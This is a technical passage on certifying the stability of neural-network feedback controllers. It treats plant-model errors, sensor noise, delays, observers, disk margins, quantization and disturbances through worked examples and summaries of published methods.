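*Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (Xue, Lindemann and Alur, 2022) deals with the same corner block in a different problem, checking whether a network's inputs and outputs satisfy a quadratic specification, such as a limit on the ratio of output size to input size. To keep the matrix sparse, earlier work had excluded specifications that link the input to the output. Xue and colleagues prove that the large inequality still splits into smaller ones without losing accuracy when these specifications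 are included.

For a skip connection, the blocks need to include the extra signal only from the layer where the skip starts to the layer where it ends. If every layer feeds all later ones, the matrix has no zero blocks and can't be split. Leaving the skip out of a layer bound would be unsound, because a layer with a gain of at most 0.5 can have a gain of up to 1.5 once its input is added to its output.

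Recurrence within a time step also removes the chain. In an equilibrium network, the neuron outputs w solve w = φ(Dw + Cx + b). If D is a full matrix, every neuron can depend on every other, so the network half of the certificate is one dense block.

Recurrence from one time step to the next is easier to handle, because the controller's memory can move to the plant's side of the cut. The network half then contains only static feedforward layers, which take the plant's and controller's states as inputs and help update both. P covers the two states jointly, including cross terms. In the two-state loop above, the solver can now use the cross term xξ, which the cut between plant and controller had ruled out.

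## Errors in the plant model

Every certificate described so far is a proof about the matrices A and B that the user supplied. If the physical plant behaves differently from that model, the proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to the real loop. Rebuilding the certificate's matrices and rechecking their sign definiteness, even in exact arithmetic, can't reveal the error, because the check takes A and B as given.

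### How much error Loop A's plant can absorb

Replace the coefficient 0.5 in Loop A's plant with an unknown number a:

x⁺ = ax − 1.2w, w = tanh(tanh x)

The whole-loop certificate used P = 1 and weights of 1.6 and 2.8 on the two sector inequalities. With these values fixed, the determinant as a function of a is −0.6544 + 2.688a − 2.52a², which equals 0.0596 at a = 0.5. It is positive only for a between about 0.38 and 0.69, so the certificate fails outside that range even where the loop is stable.

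The block method did better: with the sector [0, 1] for the whole network, it certified every a between 0.2 and 1. It doesn't even need a different multiplier for each plant, because V = x² and a weight of 2.4 work for all of them:

(ax − 1.2w)² − x² + 2.4w(x − w) = −(1 − a²)x² + 2.4(1 − a)xw − 0.96w²

Throughout that range, the right-hand side is negative except at (0, 0). Because V is the same for all these plants, the proof also covers a coefficient that changes from step to step within the range.

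At a = 0.1, the slope at the equilibrium is 0.1 − 1.2 = −1.1, and the state ends up alternating between about 0.375 and −0.375. This error is easy to mistake for a harmless one, because without a controller the plant settles faster at 0.1 than at 0.5, but a first test would expose it. At a = 1.05, which is above the range, every start within about 18.3 of the equilibrium still converges and the state diverges only from farther out, so only a test with a distant start would expose the error.

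### Pulling the uncertain part out as a block

The repair is to move whatever the user knows only roughly into a separate block Δ:

x⁺ = Ax + B₁q + B₂u, p = Cx + D₁q + D₂u, q = Δ(p)

The block Δ takes the signal p as input and outputs q. The proof needs only a quadratic constraint on p and q, not a formula for Δ. This constraint enters the LMI with its own multiplier, as the neuron constraints do.

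For Loop A, write a = 0.6 + δ with |δ| ≤ 0.3. Then p = x and q = δx, so 0.09x² − q² ≥ 0. With ε = w − 0.5x, the next state is q − 1.2ε, and the network's sector inequality becomes 0.25x² − ε² ≥ 0. Take V = x² and weights of 3 and 2.4:

(q − 1.2ε)² − x² + 3(0.09x² − q²) + 2.4(0.25x² − ε²) = −0.13x² − 2q² − 2.4qε − 0.96ε²

The right-hand side is negative unless x, q and ε are all zero. This certifies stability for every a from 0.3 to 0.9, and for any nonlinear or time-varying term q that satisfies |q| ≤ 0.3|x|.

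Some errors have memory. A flexible part keeps vibrating after the force on it stops, so q can be large while p is zero, and no such step-by-step bound holds. The robust theorem of Yin and colleagues therefore uses an IQC. It passes p and q through a linear filter with state ψ and output r, and requires

r(0)ᵀMr(0) + … + r(N)ᵀMr(N) ≥ 0 for every N ≥ 0

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The origin is an equilibrium for every Δ in the set, and Δ returns zero for zero input.
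- Δ is causal and bounded, and both Δ and the filter start at rest.
- The IQC holds over every finite horizon.
- The sector limits hold while the inputs to the first layer stay in their intervals.

Let ζ = (x, ψ) and V = ζᵀPζ, and let Pₓ be the top-left block of P. The decrease condition now requires the sum of V(ζ⁺) − V(ζ), the weighted sector terms and rᵀMr to be negative for all nonzero (ζ, w, q). The containment condition is the earlier one with zeros added for ψ. If both conditions hold, then for every Δ that satisfies the IQC, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable and every state with xᵀPₓx ≤ 1 converges to it. The solver minimizes the trace of Pₓ and can also choose M from a set described by LMIs.

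The proof needs the constraint to hold over every finite horizon. Since rᵀMr can be negative at a single step, V may rise there. But summing the decrease condition from 0 to N shows that V(ζ(N+1)) never exceeds V(ζ(0)), so the state stays in the ellipsoid and the sector limits remain valid at the next step. If the constraint held only for the infinite sum, V could exceed 1 and the sector limits could fail before the sum became nonnegative.

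The first assumption excludes constant errors, such as a motor with a fixed offset, because they move the equilibrium.

### The steering experiment and unmodelled dynamics

Yin and colleagues applied this theorem to a car keeping its lane at 28 m/s. Its four state variables are the distance to the lane edge, the heading angle relative to the road, and the rates of change of both. A network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons sets the steering angle, which the actuator limits to 30 degrees. They trained the network on roads of varying curvature but certified it for a straight road.

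The actual steering angle is the limited command plus an error q. An unknown stable linear filter produces q from the command, with a gain of at most 0.1 at every frequency. The docking controller's model contains a similar block for a 5 percent actuator error. The program certified one ellipsoid with local sectors alone and a larger one with the off-by-one constraint. Both runs include the 10 percent steering error, so they don't show how much larger the certified region would be without it.

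The allowance covers any constant steering gain between 90 and 110 percent of the nominal value, but hardly any lag. An actuator with lag might cover a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to its command at every 0.02-second step. If the command changes sign at each step, that fraction must be at least about 95 percent to keep the error within 10 percent. The filter in the IQC can help by allowing a small error for slow commands and a larger one for fast commands, provided the LMI still has a solution.

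Loop A shows the symptom of leaving such dynamics out. It can absorb any actuator error with a gain below 25 percent, since a 25 percent error could raise the output weight from 1.2 to its limit of 1.5. Now suppose the motor responds one step late and then covers 80 percent of the remaining distance:

x⁺ = 0.5x − 1.2v, v⁺ = 0.2v + 0.8 tanh(tanh x)

A test with a constant command shows no error, because v settles at exactly the commanded value. But in the feedback loop, small deviations grow by about 3 percent per step and oscillate with a period of about five steps. If the model can't reproduce an oscillation near the equilibrium, it may be missing dynamics.

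### Linearization and saturation

A linearized model is accurate only near the point of linearization. Loop B, for instance, is the linearization in the plant of

x⁺ = 1.2x + 0.02x³ − tanh x

A certificate computed from a plant model that omits the cubic term covers initial states up to 4.9, but with the term included, the state diverges from any initial value beyond about 2.79. For example, an initial state of 3 grows to 3.145 after one step. Tests with small deviations agree with the certificate, so they do not reveal this error.

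A local sector covers this error. For |x| ≤ 2, the cubic term lies between 0 and 0.08x, and tanh x lies between 0.48x and x, so x⁺ lies between 0.2x and 0.8x. This certifies [−2, 2] for the nonlinear plant. The remainder θ − sin θ in the pendulum example was the same kind of error.

Leaving out actuator saturation also makes the certified region too large. For example, the globally stable version of Loop B is no longer globally stable once the actuator clips its total command at 1. The symptom is that the command stays at its limit while the state moves away from the equilibrium. A local sector like the one used for the pendulum's torque limit accounts for the clipping.

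The designer can also avoid clipping. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) ends the controller with a tanh scaled to the actuator's range. No command can then exceed the limit, so the proof needs no separate constraint for saturation.

### Sampling a continuous plant

Physical plants move continuously, but a digital controller holds each command until the next sample. The simplest discrete model, Euler's method, assumes that the rate of change stays constant between samples. For the plant dx/dt = 0.2x + u with one sample per second, it gives x⁺ = 1.2x + u, the plant of Loop B. The exact solution is

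x⁺ = 1.221x + 1.107u

With Loop B's controller, the difference doesn't change the region of attraction. With an output weight of −2.1 instead of −1, the Euler model has a slope of 1.2 − 2.1 = −0.9 at the equilibrium, so it looks stable. The real slope is 1.221 − 2.325 ≈ −1.10, so the equilibrium is unstable. A simulation that uses the same Euler step has the same error, so the instability shows up only in a finer simulation or on the hardware.

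For a linear plant whose command is held constant between samples, the matrix exponential gives the exact A and B at the sampling times, so no error bound is necessary. For a nonlinear plant, the user has to bound the difference between the one-step formula and the true motion, and include that difference as another block. Yin and colleagues use steps of 0.02 seconds in both examples and include no such block, though the error may not be negligible. Over one step, friction alone reduces the angular velocity of their pendulum to 76.6 percent of its initial value, but an Euler step gives 73.3 percent.

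Continuous-time proofs have the opposite gap and need an allowance for the time between controller updates.

### Parameter intervals

Often the user knows the form of the plant but only a range for each coefficient. *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties* (Zhang and Xu, 2023) certifies all plants whose entries of A and B lie in given intervals. The ordinary decrease condition contains AᵀPA, which is quadratic in A. A Schur complement turns it into a larger inequality where A and B appear only in PA and PB, which makes it linear in the plant. If this inequality holds for two plants with the same P, it also holds for every weighted average of them, so it is enough to check the corners, the plants in which every entry is at one end of its interval.

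With n state variables and m commands, there are up to 2ⁿ⁽ⁿ⁺ᵐ⁾ corners, or 64 for two state variables and one command. The number of corners doubles with each further uncertain entry. Zhang and Xu use one set of multipliers for all corners. Each corner could have its own set, because the inequality is also linear in the multipliers, but this would add many unknowns.

Zhang and Xu's relaxed conditions avoid checking the corners of the uncertainty set. An uncertain entry f with |f| ≤ r contributes a term of the form 2fyz, where y and z are signals in the inequality. For any γ > 0, this term is at most γr²y² + z²/γ, a bound that does not depend on f. The solver chooses the γ values along with P. They give three versions of this idea and prove that all three accept the same P and multipliers, so the larger versions have no advantage when only the certificate matters.

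The conditions were tested on a row of carts connected by springs and dampers, with every stiffness and damping coefficient uncertain by 5 percent. The table compares the corner method with the smallest relaxed condition. Each controller has two layers of 8 or 16 tanh neurons.

| Carts | Corners: time | Relaxed: time | Corners: certified volume | Relaxed: certified volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.103 s | 0.098 s | 0.531 | 0.531 |
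| 2 | 2.15 s | 0.142 s | 288.9 | 288.2 |
| 3 | 673 s | 0.169 s | 2,051 | 2,036 |
| 4 | over 3 hours | 0.320 s | none | 22,473 |

The relaxation reduces the volume by less than 1 percent in the examples where both methods finished, but this small loss is specific to those examples. The relaxed conditions also treat each last-layer neuron's effect on the state as separately uncertain, although all neurons act through the same B.

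In a second example, Zhang and Xu reused the pendulum network of Yin and colleagues, with a pendulum length between 0.49 and 0.51 m. The certified area was 1.561 with corners and 1.560 with the relaxed conditions. Intervals are loose here because the length determines several entries in the model. The shortest pendulum has both the strongest gravity term, 20.0, and the strongest response to torque, 27.8. The intervals also include a gravity term of 20.0 with a response of 25.6, which no length produces.

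The pendulum model is linear, so the certificate covers errors in the pendulum's length but not the error from replacing sin θ with θ. The model also uses a friction coefficient of 0.05, whereas Yin and colleagues give 0.5 for the same controller. One of these values may be a misprint, but a certificate for one does not prove stability for the other.

### Certificates from measured data

If nobody has a model, measurements can take its place. Zhang, Coulson and Xu, in *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, certify a known network on a linear plant with unknown A and B. Suppose we record two steps of Loop A's plant, with inputs chosen by hand:

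- From x = 1 with w = 0, the next state is 0.5.
- From x = 0.5 with w = 1, the next state is −0.95.

Any pair (x, w) equals (x − 0.5w) times the first pair plus w times the second. By linearity, the next state is 0.5(x − 0.5w) − 0.95w = 0.5x − 1.2w. The recorded data can therefore replace A and B in the decrease condition. For noiseless data, Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting LMI is equivalent to the model-based one, and it has the same size.

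The data must contain n + m linearly independent pairs of state and command. This excitation condition can fail if the user records the plant with its controller running. Near Loop A's equilibrium, w nearly equals x, so the user can learn only that x⁺ ≈ −0.7x. The plant x⁺ = 1.1x − 1.8w would produce nearly the same recording, but its loop diverges if it starts beyond about 13.7. Zhang and colleagues warn that closed-loop data may not be rich enough and point to experiments on the plant alone with designed inputs.

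Many plants fit the same noisy data. Zhang and colleagues collect the unknown errors in a matrix E, assume that EQEᵀ ≺ R for known Q and R, and look for a certificate that holds for every plant consistent with this bound. The result depends on the bound being true. In the example, a first measurement of 0.5 with an error of at most 0.1 puts a between 0.4 and 0.6, where Loop A is stable. If the error were actually 0.4, a could be 0.1, and the loop would oscillate.

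Hu and colleagues extend the approach to nonlinear plants and train the controller together with a neural Lyapunov function. They assume that the rate of change of the state is a combination of known functions, such as θ and sin θ, with unknown coefficients. The list of functions may include extra ones, but the proof is invalid if it omits one that the plant needs, such as a type of friction. The excitation condition now requires the matrix of recorded values of these functions to have full row rank. They also assume that noise affects only the measured rates of change and that its total size has a known bound.

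In Hu and colleagues' noisy pendulum example, 50 samples with errors of at most 0.01 were enough for the solver dReal to confirm the Lyapunov conditions for all plants consistent with the data, except in a small ball around the equilibrium. dReal uses interval arithmetic to search a region for counterexamples. A quadratic Lyapunov function covers the ball, but this part is less rigorous because Hu and colleagues estimate the necessary bounds on second derivatives from densely sampled points, and a sampled maximum can be too low.

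The assumed bound on the total noise grows with the number of samples, and Hu and colleagues report that the conditions become harder to satisfy with more data, although they could still certify the pendulum with 1,000 samples.

### Branch and bound for the known nonlinearities

Quadratic constraints are necessary for the parts of a plant that have no known formula. The formulas for sin θ, saturation and the network itself are known, and replacing them with quadratic constraints discards information. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) therefore keeps the exact formulas for the known parts and uses quadratic constraints only for the unknown ones.

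The program α,β-CROWN verifies the result by computing a guaranteed lower bound on a function over a box of inputs. If the bound isn't positive, the program splits the box and computes a bound on each piece, a method called branch and bound. An unknown block has no formula to evaluate, but a bound such as |q| ≤ 0.25|p| is equivalent to q = 0.25tp for some t between −1 and 1, so the program can treat t as one more input.

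The program checks two conditions for all states with V(x) ≤ ρ, all allowed disturbances d and all allowed q. The next state x⁺ must satisfy V(x⁺) ≤ ρ, and V(x⁺) − V(x) must not exceed the supply rate s(d, e), where e is the performance output. Junnarkar and colleagues call a loop that meets both conditions robustly dissipative on that set.

The method was tested on a pendulum with a torque limit of 0.75 Nm and a recurrent controller with two states and eight neurons. One experiment certifies that the gain from a torque disturbance to the plant state is at most 100, for disturbances of up to 0.075 Nm. The other certifies stability with an unknown input error of up to 25 percent. The table gives the total computation time and the certified area in the plane of angle and angular velocity.

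| Method | Gain: area | Gain: time | Stability: area | Stability: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic constraints for all nonlinearities | 0.16 | 0.03 min | 0.80 | 0.03 min |
| Branch and bound, same controller and V | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| Branch and bound, trained V | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
| Branch and bound, trained V and controller | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

The first two rows use the same loop and the same V, so the jump between them comes from the looser description of the known nonlinearities. Training adds much less. The factor of 78 between the first and last areas probably overstates the advantage over LMI methods, because the baseline keeps P fixed and only enlarges its level set. Yin and colleagues' program would choose P for the region.

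The 25 percent bound has to hold at every step, so it covers a wrong motor gain but not a motor with lag. Extending the method to integral quadratic constraints would cover the lag, but that is future work. The check also leaves out a small ball around the equilibrium, where a separate local proof is necessary. The certificate applies to Euler models of the plant and controller with a step of 0.01 seconds, so the proof doesn't cover sampling error.

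## Sensor errors, delays and partial measurements

A stability certificate may not apply to the real loop even if its plant model is correct, because the network acts on sensor readings rather than the state itself. The proofs so far assume that the network receives x(k) exactly and without delay. Loop A tolerates limited errors in the readings, but it becomes unstable if they arrive one sample late.

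### Scale errors and noise

If the sensor reports (1 + c)x, the slope of Loop A lies between 0.5 − 1.2(1 + c) and 0.5, so it stays above −1 for c below 0.25. The loop therefore converges from every starting state if the sensor reads less than 25 percent too high. If it reads 20 percent too high, each step shrinks the state by at least 6 percent, compared with 30 percent for a perfect sensor. Low readings do not prevent convergence because this plant settles without feedback. Loop B needs feedback to be stable, and its equilibrium becomes unstable if the sensor reports less than 20 percent of the true value.

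An unknown scale error in the sensor enters the LMI in the same way as an uncertain plant coefficient, except that the uncertain block sits between the sensor and the network. The first layer then receives x + q, where the measurement error q satisfies c²x² − q² ≥ 0.

Noise does not shrink with the state, so it needs a different kind of claim. Let the network read x + ν with |ν| ≤ n. The slope of tanh(tanh x) is at most 1, so the noise changes the command by at most 1.2n:

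|x⁺| ≤ 0.7|x| + 1.2n

Any excess of |x| over 1.2n/0.3 = 4n shrinks to zero over time. For small n, noise that always has the same sign as the state brings |x| close to this limit. A constant offset of n has a much smaller effect, moving the equilibrium to about −0.71n.

The LMI treats ν as an extra input. Junnarkar and colleagues allow for this in their dissipativity condition, where the disturbance d can also enter the measurement equation. For Loop A, let w be the output of the last neuron. The network's sector inequality becomes w(x + ν − w) ≥ 0. With V = (10/3)x² and a weight of 6.4,

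V(x⁺) − V(x) + 6.4w(x + ν − w) + x² − 16ν² = −16(ν − 0.2w)² − 1.5(x − 0.8w)²

The right-hand side is never positive, so the gain from noise to state is at most 4. In a regional certificate, the noise also takes up part of the activation intervals. If it can shift the input of first-layer neuron i by up to nᵢ, the containment condition must use rᵢ − nᵢ in place of rᵢ.

### A known delay

If the reading arrives one sample late, Loop A becomes

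x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − 1.2 tanh(tanh x(k−1))

Near zero, both tanh functions act like the identity. Substituting x(k) = zᵏ gives the characteristic polynomial z² − 0.5z + 1.2. Its roots are complex conjugates with product 1.2, so each has magnitude √1.2 ≈ 1.095. Small deviations grow by about 9.5 percent per step until the state swings between roughly −0.65 and 0.65. A late command has the same effect as a late reading here, because the network has no memory.

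No Lipschitz bound on the network can be used to detect this problem, because the bound is 1 with or without the delay. Layer-by-layer methods return the same number for the stable loop and the unstable one. *An Overview of Integral Quadratic Constraints for Delayed Nonlinear and Parameter-Varying Systems* (Pfifer and Seiler, 2015) describes a constant delay as multiplication by e^(−jωτ) at each frequency ω, where τ is the delay. This factor has magnitude 1, so the delay changes the timing of a signal but not its size. The proof for Loop A relied on timing because it used the fact that the network's output has the same sign as the current state.

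The small-gain test does not use signs, so a loop that passes it can tolerate any constant delay. Reduce Loop A's output weight to 0.4 and let q be the delayed output of the network. If the delay starts with nothing stored, the sum of q² up to any time is at most the sum of w², and w² ≤ x². With V = x² and a weight of 0.4 on both constraints, the terms in w² cancel and leave

(0.5x − 0.4q)² − x² + 0.4(x² − q²) = −0.35x² − 0.4xq − 0.24q²

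This is negative except at (0, 0), for any delay. The proof requires the plant's gain as well as the network's. Loop A with its original weight fails the test.

We can model a known delay by storing the old readings as additional states. One sample of delay in Loop A adds the state s, with s⁺ = x, and the network reads s instead of x. A delay of d samples on p measured signals adds dp states. For example, if a pendulum is sampled every 0.02 seconds, a delay of 0.1 seconds on both of its states adds ten states.

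With an output weight of 0.8, the delayed loop has a global certificate. Take V = x² − 0.5xs + 0.85s² and a weight of 1.6 on w(s − w). With all signs reversed, the matrix of the decrease condition is

| | x | s | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.15 | −0.25 | 0.2 |
| s | −0.25 | 0.85 | −0.8 |
| w | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.96 |

The leading minors are 0.15, 0.065 and 0.0124, so the loop is stable. The cross term −0.5xs is necessary, because without it this method certifies only weights below 0.5. The proof covers a delay of exactly one sample, and the same loop is unstable with a delay of two samples.

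### An unknown delay

If the delay is unknown, an IQC can cover a range of delays. Pfifer and Seiler separate the undelayed signal from the error that the delay causes, v(t − τ) − v(t). At frequency ω, the gain of this error is 2|sin(ωτ/2)|, which is small for slow signals and reaches 2 for fast ones. They choose a filter intended to have at least this much gain for every delay up to a maximum τ̄. The constraint then limits the error's energy to at most that of the filtered signal. The Lyapunov function includes the filter's states, as it does for unmodelled plant dynamics.

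The filter Pfifer and Seiler print is slightly too small: its gain at low frequencies is about 0.986a, where a = ωτ̄, but it must be at least a. Multiplying the filter by 1.02 makes it valid. They also recommend giving the solver several such constraints and letting it choose their weights, because the constraint that looks tightest does not always give the best result.

A delay that varies over time can also amplify a signal. If it changes by at most r seconds per second, with r below 1, its gain is at most 1/√(1 − r), or about 1.41 for r = 0.5. Proofs for several constant delays therefore do not cover a delay that switches between them.

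For some plants, a single proof covers every constant delay. *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (Montazeri and Siami, 2025) studies positive systems, whose states stay nonnegative if they start nonnegative. It bounds the network between two linear controllers. The total delayed feedback must stay nonnegative at the lower bound, and the loop without delay must be stable at the upper bound. If both conditions hold, the loop converges for every constant delay when it starts from nonnegative past states within the region where the bounds hold.

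In their example, every entry of the plant's delayed coupling matrix is 3. The trained network subtracts between 2.44 and 3, which leaves a small positive coupling. Loop A's delayed feedback is negative, so this theorem does not apply to it. Montazeri and Siami report that their check takes about 50 microseconds and certifies a case in which an IQC method fails. The comparison is hard to interpret because the delay constraint they print for the IQC method adds a positive term to a matrix that must be negative definite, so the method as printed could not certify any loop.

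### Partial measurements, filters and observers

Many sensors measure only some of the state variables. If the measurement is y = Cx, the controller becomes u = π(Cx). Yin and colleagues note that they can adapt their decrease condition to this case just by replacing the first weight matrix W¹ with W¹C. The containment condition needs the same replacement, because it bounds the inputs to the first layer.

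The new LMI may have no solution because the loop is unstable. For example, suppose a cart with position p and velocity v follows p⁺ = p + v and v⁺ = v + u, and the network reads only p. Near the equilibrium, u ≈ −gp for some number g, and the characteristic polynomial is z² − 2z + 1 + g. The loop is unstable if g is positive, because the product of the roots exceeds 1, and if g is negative, because one root is real and greater than 1. If g is zero, the cart drifts. Therefore, no smooth memoryless network can stabilize this cart. A controller that also stores the previous position can estimate the velocity, and u = −0.1p − 0.4(p − p_previous) stabilizes the cart.

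The certificate has to treat the remembered value as a state of the loop. The same holds for a filter that smooths the readings, although engineers often regard it as part of the sensor. Suppose Loop B's network reads

m(k) = 0.9m(k−1) + 0.1x(k)

This filter is stable, never amplifies a signal and passes a constant reading unchanged. But it responds slowly, and adding it to the loop makes small deviations grow by about 4 percent per step. A certificate that omits the filter would still cover starting states up to 4.9.

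An observer is a model of the plant that runs inside the controller and corrects its state estimate with each measurement. For linear loops with an exact model, a stable observer and a stable controller always form a stable loop. This does not hold in general for a neural network controller with a limited region of attraction. For example, suppose Loop B starts at x = 4.5, inside its region of attraction, and its observer starts at 0 and halves its error at every step. The first command is then 0, so the state moves to 5.4 and never returns.

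The remedy in both cases is to certify the plant state and the controller's internal state together, using one matrix P. The certified set then limits the initial estimation error as well as the initial state. If the observer's model is wrong, the estimation error also depends on the plant state, so a separate proof that the error shrinks no longer holds.

### Gain, phase and disk margins

Control engineers usually state how much error a loop tolerates as stability margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain can grow before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees, that the loop tolerates at the frequency where a signal returns from one trip around the loop with its size unchanged. Both come from the linearized loop. For Loop A near its equilibrium:

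| Margin | Value |
|---|---|
| Gain margin | 1.25 |
| Phase margin | 55° |
| Delay that uses up the phase margin | 0.54 samples |
| Disk margin | α = 0.22 |

The phase margin of 55 degrees applies to a signal that advances by 101 degrees per sample, so a delay of one sample adds a phase lag of nearly twice the margin.

Each of the first two margins assumes that nothing else changes. A gain increase of 20 percent and a lag of 23 degrees are both harmless alone in Loop A, but together they bring it to the edge of instability. The disk margin covers such combinations. In its symmetric form, it multiplies the loop by any factor

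(1 + δ/2)/(1 − δ/2), where δ is a complex number with |δ| < α

Real values of δ change only the gain, and imaginary values change only the phase. For Loop A, α = 0.22 guarantees stability under a gain factor between 0.8 and 1.25 alone, a phase change of up to 12.7 degrees alone, or any combination of the two inside the disk.

Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, extend this margin to loops with a neural network. They replace the number δ with an unknown block that has gain below α and may be nonlinear or vary over time. They combine the constraint on this block with the neurons' sector inequalities in one LMI for the closed loop, including any internal controller state. Bisection over α then finds the largest margin that the LMI can certify for a finished controller.

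The unknown block sits at the plant's input, so the disk margin covers a wrong motor gain or some actuator lag. A sensor error passes through the nonlinear network first, so it needs its own block. The margin does not cover a pure delay either, because its phase lag grows with frequency and eventually exceeds the margin's phase allowance. If the allowance is 20 degrees, a one-millisecond delay exceeds it above about 56 Hz. Pfifer and Seiler's frequency-dependent filter is the appropriate constraint for delays.

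Engineers computed delay margins for neural controllers before certificates of this kind were available. In *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations* (2018), Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou trained 27 networks, with one to nine hidden layers of 50, 100 or 200 neurons, to imitate power-optimal flight of a quadcopter in two dimensions. For each network, they linearized the motion near hovering, fed the network a delayed state, and found the shortest delay that made the linearized loop unstable.

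The three networks with one hidden layer tolerated delays of 0.134 to 0.140 seconds, and the deeper ones only 0.022 to 0.091 seconds. But the shallow networks imitated the optimal commands worst, with average errors at least 2.5 times as large as those of the deeper networks. Among the deeper networks, Izzo and colleagues found no clear relation between architecture and delay tolerance. The results apply only near hovering and do not include a region of attraction.

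### Training for a disk margin

Junnarkar and colleagues also train networks to keep a chosen disk margin. After each reinforcement learning step, a semidefinite program checks whether the new controller still has the margin. If the check fails, two further programs move the weights to a nearby controller that passes. The original condition is not jointly convex in the weights and the Lyapunov matrix, so the first program uses transformed variables, in which only the multiplier of the unknown block has to stay fixed. The second returns to the original variables and finds the closest weights that the new Lyapunov matrix certifies.

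They tested the method in simulation on a cart with a flexible rod, as in their dissipativity work. The only measurement was the position of the rod's tip. The required margin was α = 0.353, which corresponds to a gain margin of 3 decibels (a factor of about 1.4) and a phase margin of 20 degrees. The reward is higher when the state and the force are small, and it cannot exceed 4,000. The table gives approximate averages over three training runs.

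| Controller | Guaranteed margin | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two unconstrained neural networks | none | 3,000 |
| Neural network with two internal states and 16 neurons | α = 0.353 | 2,250 |
| Linear controller trained the same way | α = 0.353 | 1,500 |

The margin reduces the reward by about a quarter, but the constrained network still clearly beats a linear controller with the same guarantee. The guarantee again applies to the rigid model, while training and testing used the flexible one. With the usual stiffness of steel, the flexible model resonates near 39 Hz, where the tip moves about 32 times as far as the rigid model predicts. The disk permits a factor of at most 1.43, so the theorem does not cover the flexible cart, although the simulations suggest that the controller works on it.

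### Learned and camera-based estimates

A second neural network often estimates the state from camera images. The stability proof needs a bound on the error of this estimate that holds for every state in the certified region and for every image the camera might take there, whatever the lighting or background. A useful form is

|estimate − x| ≤ c|x| + n

The first part acts like a scale error and the second like noise. In Loop A, the earlier calculation gives |x⁺| ≤ (0.7 + 1.2c)|x| + 1.2n. The loop tolerates any c below 0.25, and the remaining error is at most 1.2n/(0.3 − 1.2c). For c = 0.1 and n = 0.05, the bound is 0.33.

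An average test error does not provide such a bound. Suppose the estimator for Loop B is perfect except between x = 4.17 and x = 4.20, where a reflection makes it report 0. For states spread evenly between −4.5 and 4.5, the average error is only 0.014, and a test on 200 random states misses the faulty band about half the time. But if the state starts at 4.18, the controller receives 0 and issues no command, so the state moves to 5.016 and then diverges.

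Violations can still be frequent even if a large test finds none. If 10,000 independent test images all meet the bound, then with 95 percent confidence at most about 3 in 10,000 images violate it. At 50 images per second, that still allows one violation every 67 seconds on average. Even this estimate assumes that the mix of images in operation is the same as in the test. In operation, successive images are similar, so the estimator may repeat an error for many steps in a row.

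If the scene is simple enough to model, a Lipschitz bound can extend test results to a guaranteed error bound for every state in the tested region. Suppose the estimate produced by the camera and network together changes by at most 20 per unit change of a single state variable. The error then changes by at most 21 per unit, because the true value itself changes by 1. If tests cover the region in steps of 0.01, no state is more than 0.005 from a tested one, so the error everywhere is at most the largest measured error plus 0.105. The result holds only for the modelled scene, and a new shadow or a dirty lens can invalidate it.

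### Quantized weights and low-precision arithmetic

Engineers often store a controller's weights with fewer digits than in training. Rounding changes the network, so the certificate must use the rounded weights. In Loop A, each of the three weights can be up to 7.7 percent too large before their combined effect reaches the 25 percent limit. Rounding to bfloat16, a 16-bit format common on machine-learning hardware, changes a number by at most 0.4 percent, which seems safe.

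Rounding the weights may not be safe if large weights cancel. Suppose two neurons both compute tanh(tanh x) and have output weights of 198.4 and −199.6. The weights sum to −1.2, which gives Loop A. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers of this size are 1 apart, so the weights round to 198 and −200. Their sum is now −2, the slope at the equilibrium is −1.5, and the loop is unstable. Rebuilding the certificate's matrices with the stored weights would reveal this. Rounding the biases can also move the equilibrium, so it has to be recomputed.

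Rounding during operation acts like noise. If the sensor rounds to the nearest multiple of h, the error is at most h/2, and Loop A's state ends up within 2h of zero. For small h, the state may never converge, because it can alternate forever between about 1.6h and −1.6h. If the hardware also rounds both neuron outputs to the nearest multiple of h, those two errors alone change the command by up to 1.2h and can leave a state error of up to 4h. In 8-bit arithmetic with outputs between −1 and 1, h is 1/128, so 4h is about 0.03.

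Rounding to the nearest multiple of h can double a small value, since 0.5h may become h, so the rounded neuron no longer lies in the sector [0, 1]. Rounding towards zero never increases a value's magnitude or changes its sign. If both of Loop A's neurons round this way, they stay in the sector [0, 1], the whole-loop certificate holds unchanged, and the state converges to zero. The rounded functions still have jumps, so slope restrictions and the Lipschitz bound no longer hold.

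An unstable plant does not converge even with this rounding. If Loop B's sensor rounds towards zero, it reports every state smaller than h as 0, and the plant pushes the state outwards again. For small h, the state ends up moving within about 1.2h of the equilibrium, so a certificate can only prove that the state stays in a region like this around the equilibrium.

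## Disturbances and lost equilibria

Sensor errors reach the plant through the controller, but wind, friction and changing loads act on it directly. We model these as a disturbance d(k) added to the plant equation. The convergence proofs for Loops A and B assume that d is zero. A constant nonzero d affects the two loops very differently.

### The same push in both loops

The whole-loop program certified that Loop B converges from every state in [−4.9, 4.9]. With a constant push, the loop becomes

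x⁺ = 1.2x − tanh x + d

In one step, the state changes by d − (tanh x − 0.2x). The term in brackets is the net pull towards zero, the controller's command minus the plant's own growth. For positive x, the pull is largest where the slope of tanh equals 0.2, at x ≈ 1.44. There tanh x = √0.8 ≈ 0.894, and the pull is about 0.606. If d is smaller than this, a state that starts at 0 rises until the pull equals d. If d is larger, it exceeds the pull at every positive state, so the state grows without limit even from 0, the old equilibrium. The only equilibrium left is an unstable one near −8.

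A short test can miss this. With d = 0.61, the state takes about 110 steps to get from 0 to 5. After 50 steps it is still near 1.46 and moves by less than 0.005 per step, which looks like convergence.

In Loop A, the slope calculation from the first section gives |x⁺| ≤ 0.7|x| + |d|. If |d(k)| never exceeds d̄, repeating this bound gives

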